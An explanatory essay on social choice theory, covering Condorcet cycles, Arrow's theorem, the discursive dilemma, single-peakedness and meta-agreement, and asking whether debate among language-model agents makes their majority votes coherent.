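# Deliberation before voting among AI agents: does debate make collective judgments coherent?

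## Why majority voting can contradict itself, and what debate adds

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' opinions into one collective decision. The theory starts from a profile, which lists what each member judges or prefers. Aggregation turns that profile into a single judgment or ranking by a fixed rule, such as majority voting. In deliberation, members exchange reasons and information, and may revise their views, before they vote. Since the 1990s, some theorists of deliberative democracy have argued that discussion can protect a vote from contradictions that voting alone can produce. Computer scientists now run a similar sequence with AI. In multi-agent debate, several agents built on large language models (programs trained to produce text) answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own, and then vote or submit their answers to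 a judge.

### Cycles

With two options, majority voting has a strong claim to be the right rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule accepts every possible profile, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds positively to changes in the votes. With three options it can break down, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in eighteenth-century France. Take three voters who rank x, y and z:

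| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Each voter's own ranking is consistent, yet every option loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the winner, because the option introduced last always wins. If the first vote is between x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If it is between y and z, y wins and then loses to x.

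One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of the following conditions, which Christian List's *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) sets out in plain terms:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any possible profile of individual rankings.
- Collective rationality: the result is a proper ranking, without cycles.
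- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how members rank x against y, not on where they put z.
- Non-dictatorship: no single member always determines the result.

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker used these results to challenge a popular picture of democracy. If majority preferences can run in a circle, and every alternative rule has some defect, then there may be no coherent "will of the people" for an election to reveal. List reports that this interpretation has become less influential, partly because cycles seem to be rare in practice. The high estimates of their frequency come from a model in which each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, an assumption that makes cycles as probable as they can be. Even in that model, with three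 voters and three options, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. In a large electorate, many slight departures from equal likelihood push the probability towards zero. So although voting cannot rule out cycles, it perhaps does not usually produce them.

### Connected claims

The same fault appears when a group votes on whether statements are true. Suppose three agents judge the statements a, "if a then b", and b. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, use a climate example in which a is the claim that greenhouse gas concentrations will pass a certain level by 2050, and b is the claim that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

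| | a | If a then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's judgments are consistent, but the group's judgments in the bottom row are not: the group accepts a, accepts that a implies b, and rejects b. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The idea grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract existed, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

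List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable, but each doubts a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore wins by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the reasons and infers the conclusion must make the sacrifice, even though all three workers oppose it.

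List and Pettit proved a counterpart to Arrow's theorem. For a set of claims that includes two basic statements and their conjunction, no rule for combining individual judgments can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must work for any profile of rational individual judgments (universal domain), ignore who holds which view (anonymity), and decide each claim only from the members' verdicts on that claim, in the same way for every claim (systematicity). The group's judgments must be complete, consistent and closed under deduction, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. The same result holds if "or" or "if-then" connects the two statements.

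Later theorems ruled out several ways to avoid the result. List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009) recounts that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees dropped anonymity and found that only dictatorships remained. Philippe Mongin greatly weakened systematicity, requiring independence only for the basic statements, but added respect for unanimity. He still got dictatorships for some sets of claims. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, and Dietrich and List then worked out exactly which sets of claims lead to impossibility results under given conditions. The newest theorem, from Dietrich and List, also covers numerical estimates. In their example, three experts estimate productivity per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median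 estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

Majority voting can contradict itself whenever three or more claims can conflict jointly while any smaller selection of them is compatible, as with a, "if a then b" and not-b. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent exactly when the constraints on a rational answer can be written as conditions that each link at most two issues. Condorcet cycles can arise because rankings don't meet this requirement. If each ranking is written as yes-or-no answers to "is x better than y?", "is y better than z?" and "is x better than z?", the condition that the answers form an orderly ranking links three issues at once.

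### The condition that discussion might make unnecessary

The conditions cannot all hold together, so a group has to give one up. It can appoint an authority to settle conflicts, which violates anonymity. It can vote only on the premises and infer the rest, which violates systematicity and may override the members' own conclusions. Or it can require more than a two-thirds majority for every claim, which ensures consistency in the examples above but leaves some questions unanswered.

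Advocates of deliberation instead relax universal domain, the requirement that a voting rule handle every possible profile. A rule that must do so will fail on some profiles, but if discussion before the vote reliably steers members away from those profiles, ordinary majority voting will work. List and Pettit call this the convergence strategy, and they doubt in passing whether deliberation always builds convergence. Unlike the other escapes, this one leaves the voting rule unchanged and makes the guarantee of consistency depend on a factual claim about what discussion does to people's views.

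Much less than unanimity is enough to remove a cycle. If voter 3 in the earlier example swaps the lower two options, from z, x, y to z, y, x, the voters still have three different favourites. But y now beats both x and z, and z beats x, so there is no cycle. This is because all three rankings now fit one line running from x through y to z, a pattern theorists call single-peaked. The hope is that discussion leads people to this sort of meta-agreement, a common view of what dimension they disagree along. Riker accepted that voters with such a shared view would get a consistent result, but thought discussion would produce that view only on minor issues.

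### How language models debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the AI procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The version below includes the final vote that is now usual.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone. This blind answer is the first-round ballot.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response.
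3. The program repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds.
4. A fixed rule, commonly a majority vote, turns the last round's answers into one.

In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. In one example, two agents solve a school math problem about the number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent confused itself with an unnecessary variable and answered 225. The second correctly answered 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first made a new mistake about the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it answered 595.

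Researchers do not agree on what counts as debate. Du and colleagues had agents work towards a common answer, while other early designs dropped that aim or pitted agents against each other before a judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies. They counted a design as debate only if at least two AI agents work on the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes a single model criticising its own draft. They found that in most designs every agent sees every other agent's messages word for word, the connections between agents never change, and a vote decides the answer. They concluded that researchers settled on this pattern by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

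Debates can be set up in many other ways. The agents may be copies of one model or come from different developers, and designers may give them roles such as critic or moderator. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, uses a directed graph to show which agents can read which others, with each arrow pointing from an agent to one that can read it. Some systems split the agents into subgroups that pass on only summaries. Many studies stop the debate after three or four rounds, and some stop it as soon as all the agents agree. At the end, a designated judge may choose the answer, the agents may have to reach consensus, or they may vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) examines whether debate yields better answers than voting straight after the blind round, modelling each round of debate as an update of the agents' beliefs.

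### Where the paradoxes can arise

Much of the research on debate uses tasks on which neither paradox can easily occur. Motger and colleagues list BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects) among the common benchmarks. The usual ballot is also simple. In the basic voting prompt of *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each agent sees a numbered list of proposed solutions and replies with one number. Counting these votes may produce a tie, or a winner that most agents did not choose, but not a cycle, because the agents do not rank the solutions.

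Tillmann seems too quick to infer from Arrow's theorem that no optimal decision procedure exists for debating agents. The theorem is about combining rankings, and an agent that names one answer has not supplied a ranking. Also, when a question has a correct answer, a designer can prefer the procedure that is right more often.

Some systems do use rankings. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes ranked voting, in which agents rank the proposed answers and the answer with the best combined ranking wins. This method always produces a winner or a tie, so it may hide a cycle in the underlying preferences. Cycles can also occur whenever several agents rank research proposals, job candidates or draft texts and someone compares the options pair by pair.

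Outside benchmarks, connected claims are probably more common than independent ones. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) notes that cooperating agents have to decide together what to believe, which goal to pursue and which plan to follow. One of its examples is a film recommender that should suggest *The Lord of the Rings* if the user is over thirteen, has watched at least two other fantasy films and has not expressed a dislike of the books. If those conditions are also necessary, and three agents each doubt a different one, then a majority affirms every condition but every agent rejects the recommendation, as in the workers' case. A diagnosis and its supporting findings have the same structure, as do a forecast and the estimates it is built from.

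Suppose a group of agents would have contradicted itself in an immediate vote but reaches a consistent result after debating. The agents may still disagree, but along one shared line, like the voters after the swap. Or they may have converged, either because one of them gave a good reason or through conformity, adopting an answer because others held it. The final vote looks equally coherent in all three cases.

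The gem problem shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent was persuaded or merely copied another's answer. When the first agent settled on 595, it said it agreed with the second agent but never identified its own mistake about the emeralds. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which copying a neighbour's first answer cannot explain. However, *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority positions of debating groups with the answers that the underlying model gave when asked directly, and the two usually matched, even though the agents had started from different evidence and positions. The shared answer could still be right, but the match suggests that the model's existing leanings may have influenced the group's position more than the arguments did. The central question is whether debate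 among language-model agents tends to produce structured disagreement, justified agreement or mere sameness.

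## Patterns of disagreement that keep majority voting consistent

In the best known of these patterns, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black described in 1948, people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The pattern fits decisions about quantities. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the examples of a parliament setting a tax rate and housemates setting a thermostat. We would not normally expect a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% to prefer 70% to 40%.

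### Single-peaked rankings

A voter's ranking is single-peaked on a left-to-right order of the options if, whenever two options lie on the same side of the voter's favourite, the voter prefers the nearer one. The definition doesn't restrict how the voter compares options on opposite sides of the favourite. If the options are percentages, for example, a voter whose favourite is 20% may rank 10% above or below 30%. With three options in the order x, y, z, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked: xyz, yxz, yzx and zyx. The other two, xzy and zxy, put the middle option last. For any number of options, a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no "valley", meaning an option that the voter ranks below both something to its left and something to its right.

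Any voter taken alone meets the condition, because a strict ranking is always single-peaked on the order that copies it. Even the strange politician's ranking is single-peaked if we write the tax rates in the order 20, 70, 40. List (2002) points out in *Two concepts of agreement* that the condition becomes informative only when the same order has to work for several people. A profile is single-peaked if at least one order of the options makes every member's ranking single-peaked. The order can run from urban to rural, from secular to religious, or along any other dimension.

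Agreeing on the best option isn't enough to produce such a profile. Suppose two voters both put w first, but one ranks the rest x, y, z and the other ranks them z, y, x. An option that either voter ranks last must be at an end of the line, so x and z are the ends. If y goes between x and w, the first voter's ranking has a valley at y, and if y goes between w and z, the second voter's does, so no single line fits both voters.

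Condorcet's cycle (xyz, yzx, zxy) fails for a simpler reason: each voter ranks a different option last, and a line has only two ends. The swap described earlier, which turns the third ranking from zxy into zyx, repairs this by reversing a single contest:

| Contest | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | x wins 2–1 | y wins 2–1 |
| y against z | y wins 2–1 | y wins 2–1 |
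| z against x | z wins 2–1 | z wins 2–1 |

Nobody now ranks y last, so y can take the middle of the line even though the three first choices still differ.

The same thing happens with real data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats the metrics in an AI benchmark as voters that rank models. In one case, three metrics each favour a different model, so counting first places would give a three-way tie. But the profile is single-peaked, and GPT-4-0613 beats each of the other models by two metrics to one.

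### Black's median result

Black proved that if a profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Suppose the voters are lined up by their favourites, and the middle voter's favourite is m. Everyone whose favourite is m or lies to its right, including the middle voter, prefers m to any option on its left, because m is closer to their favourite. Those voters are a majority, so m beats every option to its left. The same argument in reverse covers the options to its right.

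If five housemates want 16, 17, 19, 22 and 23 degrees, 19 wins. Against 22 it gets the votes of the three who want 19 or less, and against 17 it gets the votes of the three who want 19 or more.

Repeatedly removing the winner and applying the result to the remaining options gives a full group ranking. This works because the remaining options still form a line on which every voter is single-peaked, so they also have a winner. The group's ranking therefore contains no cycle. But it may match no voter's ranking, because a different voter can be the median at each step. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, the rankings abcd, bcda and cbad produce the majority ranking bcad.

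An even number of voters can produce ties. If two voters rank three options b, a, c and two rank them c, b, a, then a ties with c and c ties with b, while all four prefer b to a. There is still no cycle of outright victories, but "at least as good as" is no longer transitive, because a is at least as good as c and c is at least as good as b, yet a loses to b. Groups of three agents, the usual size in the debates that Du and colleagues ran, avoid tied votes as long as no agent ranks two options equally.

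If the only profiles that ever come up are single-peaked ones with an odd number of voters, pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain:

- Collective rationality holds because of Black's result.
- The Pareto principle holds because a unanimous group is also a majority.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds because each contest counts only how people rank the two options in it.
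- Non-dictatorship holds because no particular person is guaranteed to be the median.

Voters can't gain by lying either. The housemate who wants 17 degrees can't bring the temperature below 19 by claiming to want 12, because the median stays at 19. Claiming to want 21 would raise the temperature to 21, which is worse for them. This result assumes that every ballot, honest or not, must be single-peaked on the same known line.

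### Groups that almost fit

Exact single-peakedness is fragile in larger groups, because one voter with an odd ranking can destroy it. In *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019) checked 379 sets of rankings with ties from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. No set was single-peaked, even under a lenient test that required only that some way of breaking the ties make it so.

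Measuring how close a profile comes to being single-peaked is therefore more useful than only checking whether it is. The political scientist Richard Niemi suggested a measure in 1969, and *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses it to study how discussion affects people's rankings. The measure, proximity to single-peakedness (S), is the largest share of voters whose rankings are single-peaked on the same ordering of the options.

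S doesn't start from zero. If nobody reports ties, its lowest possible value with k options is

S_min = 2^(k−1) / k!

which is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. To see why, build a single-peaked ranking from the bottom up. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one option is left. That makes k−1 choices between two options, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit any given line. By symmetry, any given ranking fits 2^(k−1) of the k! possible lines. The average line therefore fits a share S_min of the voters, and the best line must do at least as well as the average.

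This means that Condorcet's cycle itself has an S of 2/3, which sounds respectable for the worst possible case. List and colleagues correct for this with an adjusted index:

S′ = (S − S_min) / (1 − S_min)

S′ runs from 0, when S is at its minimum, to 1 for a fully single-peaked profile. An S of 0.8 becomes an S′ of 0.4 with three options but about 0.77 with five, so raw values of S are not comparable between questions with different numbers of options. The correction is only rough when people report ties, because ties can push S below the minimum used in the correction.

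Majority preferences can form a cycle even when S is high. Suppose that among 101 voters, 50 rank the options xyz, 50 rank them yzx and one ranks them zxy. All but the last voter are single-peaked on the line x-y-z, so S is about 0.99. But x beats y by 51 to 50, y beats z by 100 to 1, and z beats x by 51 to 50.

The example also shows why such cases should be rare. Any two majorities in the same group share at least one voter. A voter in both the majority for x over y and the majority for z over x must rank the options z, x, y. This ranking puts the middle option last, so the voter must be one of the exceptions. If there are few exceptions, the two majorities can barely overlap, and both votes must be very close. In an odd-sized group without ties, the two winning margins add up to at most twice the number of exceptions. With no exceptions, a cycle is impossible, which is another way of proving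 Black's point.

Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, report simulations in which Niemi drew rankings of three options at random. A consistent group ranking was more likely when a larger share of the rankings was single-peaked. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles over three options and found that, in groups of 101, a Condorcet winner was more common the higher S was. According to List, the early studies suggest that consistent results are already likely when 75% of voters, or even fewer, fit one line. This is encouraging because, with three options, 75% is not far above the lowest share possible.

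List answers the objection that a voting rule shouldn't depend on people's opinions fitting certain patterns by pointing out that houses, too, are built to withstand only some conditions. Builders in Britain don't follow Californian earthquake standards, because a massive earthquake in Britain is improbable enough to ignore. On this view, majority voting is defensible wherever the combinations of opinions that would make it inconsistent are sufficiently improbable, and discussion beforehand could help make them so. This defence depends on evidence about particular groups, which a theorem can't supply.

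A single-peaked result from only three voters is very weak evidence that they share a view of what the question is about. With three options, S can only be 2/3 or 1, and 168 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings are single-peaked, so three agents that ranked the options at random would pass the test 78% of the time. List also stresses that a profile can be single-peaked without the voters thinking about the question in the same terms.

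### Why ties matter

So far every voter has had a strict ranking. People and agents are often indifferent between options, and then much depends on where the ties fall. Fitzsimmons and Lackner reproduce an example by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One | y, then x, then z |
| Two | z, then y, then x |
| Two | x, then y and z tied |

No voter has a valley on the line x-y-z, since nobody places y below both x and z. But the majorities still form a cycle, in which x beats z by 3 to 2, z beats y by 2 to 1 with two abstentions, and y beats x by 3 to 2. If the last two voters had ranked y above z, consistent with the line, instead of tying them, y would have beaten both rivals and there would have been no cycle.

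Voters can rank several options equal first without causing majority cycles, provided their rankings are all single-plateaued along the same ordering of the options. A ranking is single-plateaued if the voter's liking rises strictly towards one or more equally good favourites and falls strictly beyond them. Black's original definition also prevents cycles, because it requires a single favourite and allows ties only between options on opposite sides of it. The looser condition, which only requires that no option be ranked below options on both sides of it, allows cycles.

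Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, conclude that we should look for single-plateaued profiles when participants in a discussion may express indifference. They also argue that the usual explanation of how discussion creates a shared line for ordering the options doesn't apply to this case.

The ballot format also affects whether cycles arise. Fishburn's last two voters could be people who named their first choice and left the rest blank. If a system accepts full rankings from some agents and only a favourite from others, and counts the unranked options as tied, it can create a cycle that would not have occurred with full rankings from everyone. If every agent names only a favourite, no cycle can arise, because each contest compares two options' first-place votes.

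### Weaker conditions

Single-peakedness is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways. Of these, 48 are not single-peaked, and only 12 of those 48 produce a cycle. For example, the rankings xyz, xzy and yzx each put a different option last, but x is first on two of the three ballots and so beats both y and z by two votes to one.

In 1966, the economist Amartya Sen found a condition, called value restriction, that covers such cases. A profile satisfies it if every set of three options contains one that no voter ranks best of the three, or one that no voter ranks worst, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. Single-peakedness guarantees the "never worst" version. In the example just given, x is never in the middle. For strict rankings, value restriction holds exactly when no three voters form a Condorcet cycle over any three options.

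Majority voting can be consistent even when value restriction fails. If four voters who rank xyz join Condorcet's original three, the group still violates value restriction because it contains the three cyclic rankings. But five of the seven voters now rank xyz, so majority voting returns that ranking.

List and colleagues give two reasons why people who study deliberation concentrate on single-peakedness, even though it is more demanding than value restriction. First, people can recognise and argue about a single line along which the options are ordered, such as a trade-off between cost and environmental damage. Second, the winner is the median choice, which a group can accept as a compromise. If half a committee ranks a proposal first and the other half ranks it last, value restriction may well hold, but the group has no obvious compromise.

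### Lining up people instead of options

Yes-or-no judgments on connected claims have no favourites and no distances, so Black's condition doesn't apply to them directly. List's counterpart puts the people in order instead. A profile of judgments is unidimensionally aligned if the members can stand in a line such that, for every claim, those who accept it are all to the left of those who reject it, or all to the right. List (2011) gives a five-person example in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, using the same three claims as the climate case:

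| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| If a then b | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The majority column is identical to the column for person 3, who stands in the middle. This is because the supporters of any verdict form an unbroken block that starts at one end of the line, and a block of more than half the people must include the middle person. That person is therefore on the winning side of every vote, so if their judgments are consistent, the group's are too. This is a stronger result than single-peakedness gives, since there the collective ranking might not match any individual's.

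List suggests that a pattern like this could arise if everyone occupies some position on a common scale, perhaps from the most to the least cautious, and each claim has its own threshold on the scale, with acceptance on one side and rejection on the other. People can then disagree about nearly everything and still be aligned. Persons 1 and 5, for example, give opposite answers to all three claims. When profiles are aligned in this way and the number of people is odd, voting on each claim separately meets all of List and Pettit's conditions except universal domain.

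Alignment is not necessary either. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) introduces several other conditions that make majority judgments consistent. Some are based on an ordering of the claims rather than the people, and some involve no ordering. The most general condition extends Sen's value restriction from rankings to judgments.

The three agents in the original climate example cannot be lined up. Agent 3 is alone in rejecting a, agent 2 is alone in rejecting "if a then b", and agent 1 is alone in accepting b. An agent who is alone on a claim has to stand at one end of the line, and a line has only two ends. As with the cycle, one change fixes this. If agent 3 comes to accept b, the agents line up in the order 2, 1, 3, and the majority accepts all three claims, just as agent 1 does. The group's judgments are then consistent, even though agents 2 and 3, who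 used to agree in rejecting b, now disagree about every claim.

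## How discussion is supposed to create a shared dimension

Single-peaked profiles keep majority voting consistent, but why would discussion produce them? An older hope, which the political theorist Jon Elster summed up in 1986, was that rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, so no voting rule would be needed. List doubts that relying on unanimity is a good plan. People can agree on every fact about a new industrial development and still disagree about how much its environmental damage should count against its economic benefits. Partial progress towards unanimity also helps less than one might expect. The social choice theorist William Gehrlein found only a weak link between how similar voters' rankings were and the absence of cycles.

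Miller (1992) proposed a more modest aim in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, arguing that discussion tends to make preferences over policies single-peaked. Ten years later List supplied the terms that distinguished meta-agreement from substantive agreement, which is agreement on the answer itself. List and the political theorist John Dryzek then used the idea to reconcile the two fields in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They reasoned that people who have to defend their preferences in public must appeal to interests that others share, which helps to reveal what the decision is about. By 2021 the position was common enough for Rafiee Rad and Roy to call it the received view.

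### The three steps

The meta-agreement hypothesis consists of three claims about what happens as a group talks:

1. The members settle on one dimension as the thing the decision is about.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each member picks a favourite position on the dimension, and likes options less the further they lie from it.

List and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. As the members talk, they notice that cleaner sources tend to be more expensive, so they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn that gas is cleaner and more expensive than coal, and wind more so than gas, which gives the order coal, gas, wind. Finally, each member decides how much more they would pay for cleaner power. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

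For example, suppose three members start with the rankings coal-gas-wind, gas-wind-coal and wind-coal-gas, which is Condorcet's pattern. The third member wants clean power but puts gas last, believing it is no cleaner than coal and costs more. If the discussion corrects that belief, the third ranking becomes wind-gas-coal. This removes the cycle, as in the swap described earlier, and gas wins.

List and colleagues require only that some reasons become prominent enough for people to build a common dimension from them. The dimension doesn't have to be obvious at the start, though they expect a stronger effect where the options have a natural order. People don't need to be aware of the process, and it could even happen without discussion if they think the matter over separately and arrive at the same dimension.

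List admits that he is simplifying when he describes the first step as a question of values, the second as often a question of fact, and the third as a question of rationality. He expects the first to be the hardest. The economist Dennis Mueller had similarly judged that single-peakedness is not a very strong assumption once an issue has only one dimension, but that the assumption of only one dimension is implausible.

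### Shared words and shared meanings

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) accept that the three steps together would lead to single-peaked preferences, but they object that the steps require far more agreement than advocates admit.

If the first step leads everyone to agree that productivity is what matters, and they also agree on which policies are the most productive, they will all rank the policies from most to least productive. The group is then unanimous, but advocates of meta-agreement hoped to make unanimity unnecessary. For people to disagree along a line and still defend their positions, the line needs a value at each end, such as productivity and fairness, because hardly anyone argues for a policy because it is the least productive. The members must also treat the two values as exact opposites, so that one policy is more productive than another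 precisely when it is less fair.

The energy example works because wind is both the cleanest option and the most expensive, but this opposition between cheap and clean is easily lost. Energy conservation, for example, was an option in all six of the Texas polls that List and colleagues studied. If conservation is cheap as well as clean, it has no place on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. If everyone puts it first and ranks the other three options as before, no single line fits both the members who want cheap power and those who want clean power. Majority voting still works in this case, because conservation wins. Wind also has no place on the line wherever new wind farms cost less than new coal plants, as they now do in many places.

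The second step is no easier. It requires people who use the same word to mean the same thing by it and to hold the same beliefs about what each option would do. Ottonelli and Porello think that in many political disputes, people share a goal but disagree about which policies serve it. Their example is gender equality, which some feminists, libertarians and conservatives all appeal to. Mandatory maternity leave looks egalitarian on some understandings of the term and deeply inegalitarian on others, so people who agree that equality is the issue may put the same policy at opposite ends of the scale.

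Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement may be harder to reach than agreement on the answer. For example, different strands of feminism and liberalism have supported gender quotas in the name of equality without agreeing on what an equal society would be. They also think that forcing a debate onto one axis is harmful because it turns mere difference into opposition and exposes anyone who sees the matter differently to accusations of irrationality.

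This criticism is strongest against the ideal case, in which every member shares the dimension, the meanings and the facts. Majority voting can work with less agreement, since cycles are unlikely when most voters' preferences fit a single dimension. If discussion leads three-quarters of a large group to see energy as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, that is probably enough to avoid cycles, even if the rest never see it that way.

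But Ottonelli and Porello are right that a shared vocabulary is poor evidence of a shared dimension. Until the members rank the options, we know only that they are using the same words. The same caution applies when several language-model agents all weigh "cost" against "safety" in a transcript.

Rankings can mislead too. Porello (2016), in *Single-peakedness and semantic dimensions of preferences*, describes a committee choosing between policies a, b and c:

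| | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | c, a, b | Productivity |
| Member 2 | a, b, c | Cost |
| Member 3 | b, a, c | Fairness |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the line c-a-b, and a wins, yet the members have no reason in common. Porello also proves that an analyst can redescribe any single-peaked profile in terms of two opposed values. Here the values could be productivity and fairness. Member 2, in the middle, would prefer a to b because a is more productive and a to c because a is fairer, while a single value would explain each of the other two members' rankings. Since such a description always exists for a single-peaked profile, finding one after the vote doesn't show that anybody had it in mind.

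### Two dimensions

The guarantee no longer holds if the members agree on two dimensions rather than one. Suppose a committee has to decide how many millions to spend on cleaner air and how many on preventing power cuts. The members agree that these are the only two questions, and they know what each package contains. Each member has an ideal package and likes others less the further they lie from it on a map with one axis for each kind of spending. In the table, the first number in each pair is for clean air and the second is for preventing power cuts. The other figures are distances on the map.

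| Ideal package | x (0, 2) | y (4, 0) | z (2, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (0, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | x, y, z |
| Member 2 (6, 0) | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.7 | y, z, x |
| Member 3 (0, 6) | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 | z, x, y |

These rankings form Condorcet's cycle, even though no member is confused about the facts or the frame and each has a single peak on the map.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that majority voting on such a map has a stable winner only under special conditions. Roughly, each voter on one side of the winner must be matched by another in exactly the opposite direction. On a line, the median wins because it only needs equal numbers of voters on each side, but on a map the winner must be the median in every direction at once, and a small change in one voter's ideal point can upset this. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that if voters judge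 packages by distance from their ideal points and no stable winner exists, whoever controls the agenda can lead the group from any package to any other through a series of majority votes.

McKelvey's result assumes that someone can propose any point on the map. An agenda setter has much less control over the outcome when the group chooses from a short, fixed list, though the table shows that even three options can produce a cycle.

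If the committee voted on each kind of spending separately, it would spend nothing on either, because members 1 and 3 want no money for clean air and members 1 and 2 want none for power cuts. But members 2 and 3 would both rather spend 2 million on each than spend nothing. Separate votes avoid the cycle only because the committee never votes between those two options.

In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List proves a version of Arrow's theorem for choices with several dimensions. Arrow's problem remains even if everyone's preferences are single-peaked within each dimension. Besides the original risk that one person will dominate the others, there is a new risk that one dimension will.

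In a later review, List responds to the objection that many issues have more than one dimension. He points out that weaker conditions, such as Sen's value restriction, prevent cycles without requiring a single dimension. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks coherence depends on a single dimension, but it leaves much of why discussion should help unexplained. As List acknowledges, it is easier to think of how talking could produce single-peaked preferences than how it could produce preferences that meet only the weaker conditions.

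### When the middle option is the worst

The economist Jonathan Aldred questioned the third step, from a shared dimension to single-peaked preferences, in a 2004 comment on Dryzek and List that has the same title as their paper, *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*. This step looks like the safest, since it seems to require only that people be rational, but Ottonelli and Porello recount two of Aldred's counterexamples. People might agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order. Or they might agree on hair length, which does have an order, while one of them prefers very short and very long hair to anything in between. The usual answer to the second case is that this person is really judging by something else, such as how cool the haircut looks.

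Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, think this answer is too hasty. They imagine friends in Munich who are choosing between Japanese, Bavarian and Japanese-Bavarian food for lunch, and who agree that the question is how exotic the food should be, which makes the mixture the middle option. But one friend may like each cuisine alone and dislike the combination, just as someone can enjoy pickles on toast and jam on toast without wanting both on the same slice. Ranking Bavarian first, Japanese second and the mixture last is not irrational in any ordinary sense.

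Even one such friend can cause a cycle. Suppose the second friend's ranking is Japanese, mixture, Bavarian, and the third's is mixture, Bavarian, Japanese. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line from Japanese to Bavarian, yet a majority prefers Bavarian to Japanese, Japanese to the mixture, and the mixture to Bavarian.

A defender of the third step could say again that the first friend must care about something else, perhaps about avoiding unusual combinations, so the group never agreed on the question. Roy and Abou Zeid respond by proposing that the friends agree on a dimension when they agree on which reasons count, in this case that a restaurant is exotic and that it is conventional. The Japanese restaurant is exotic, the Bavarian one is conventional, and the mixed one is both. The friends can agree on these reasons and still weigh the combinations differently. The first friend can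 hold that conventional alone is best, exotic alone is second and both together are worst, without bringing in any further reason.

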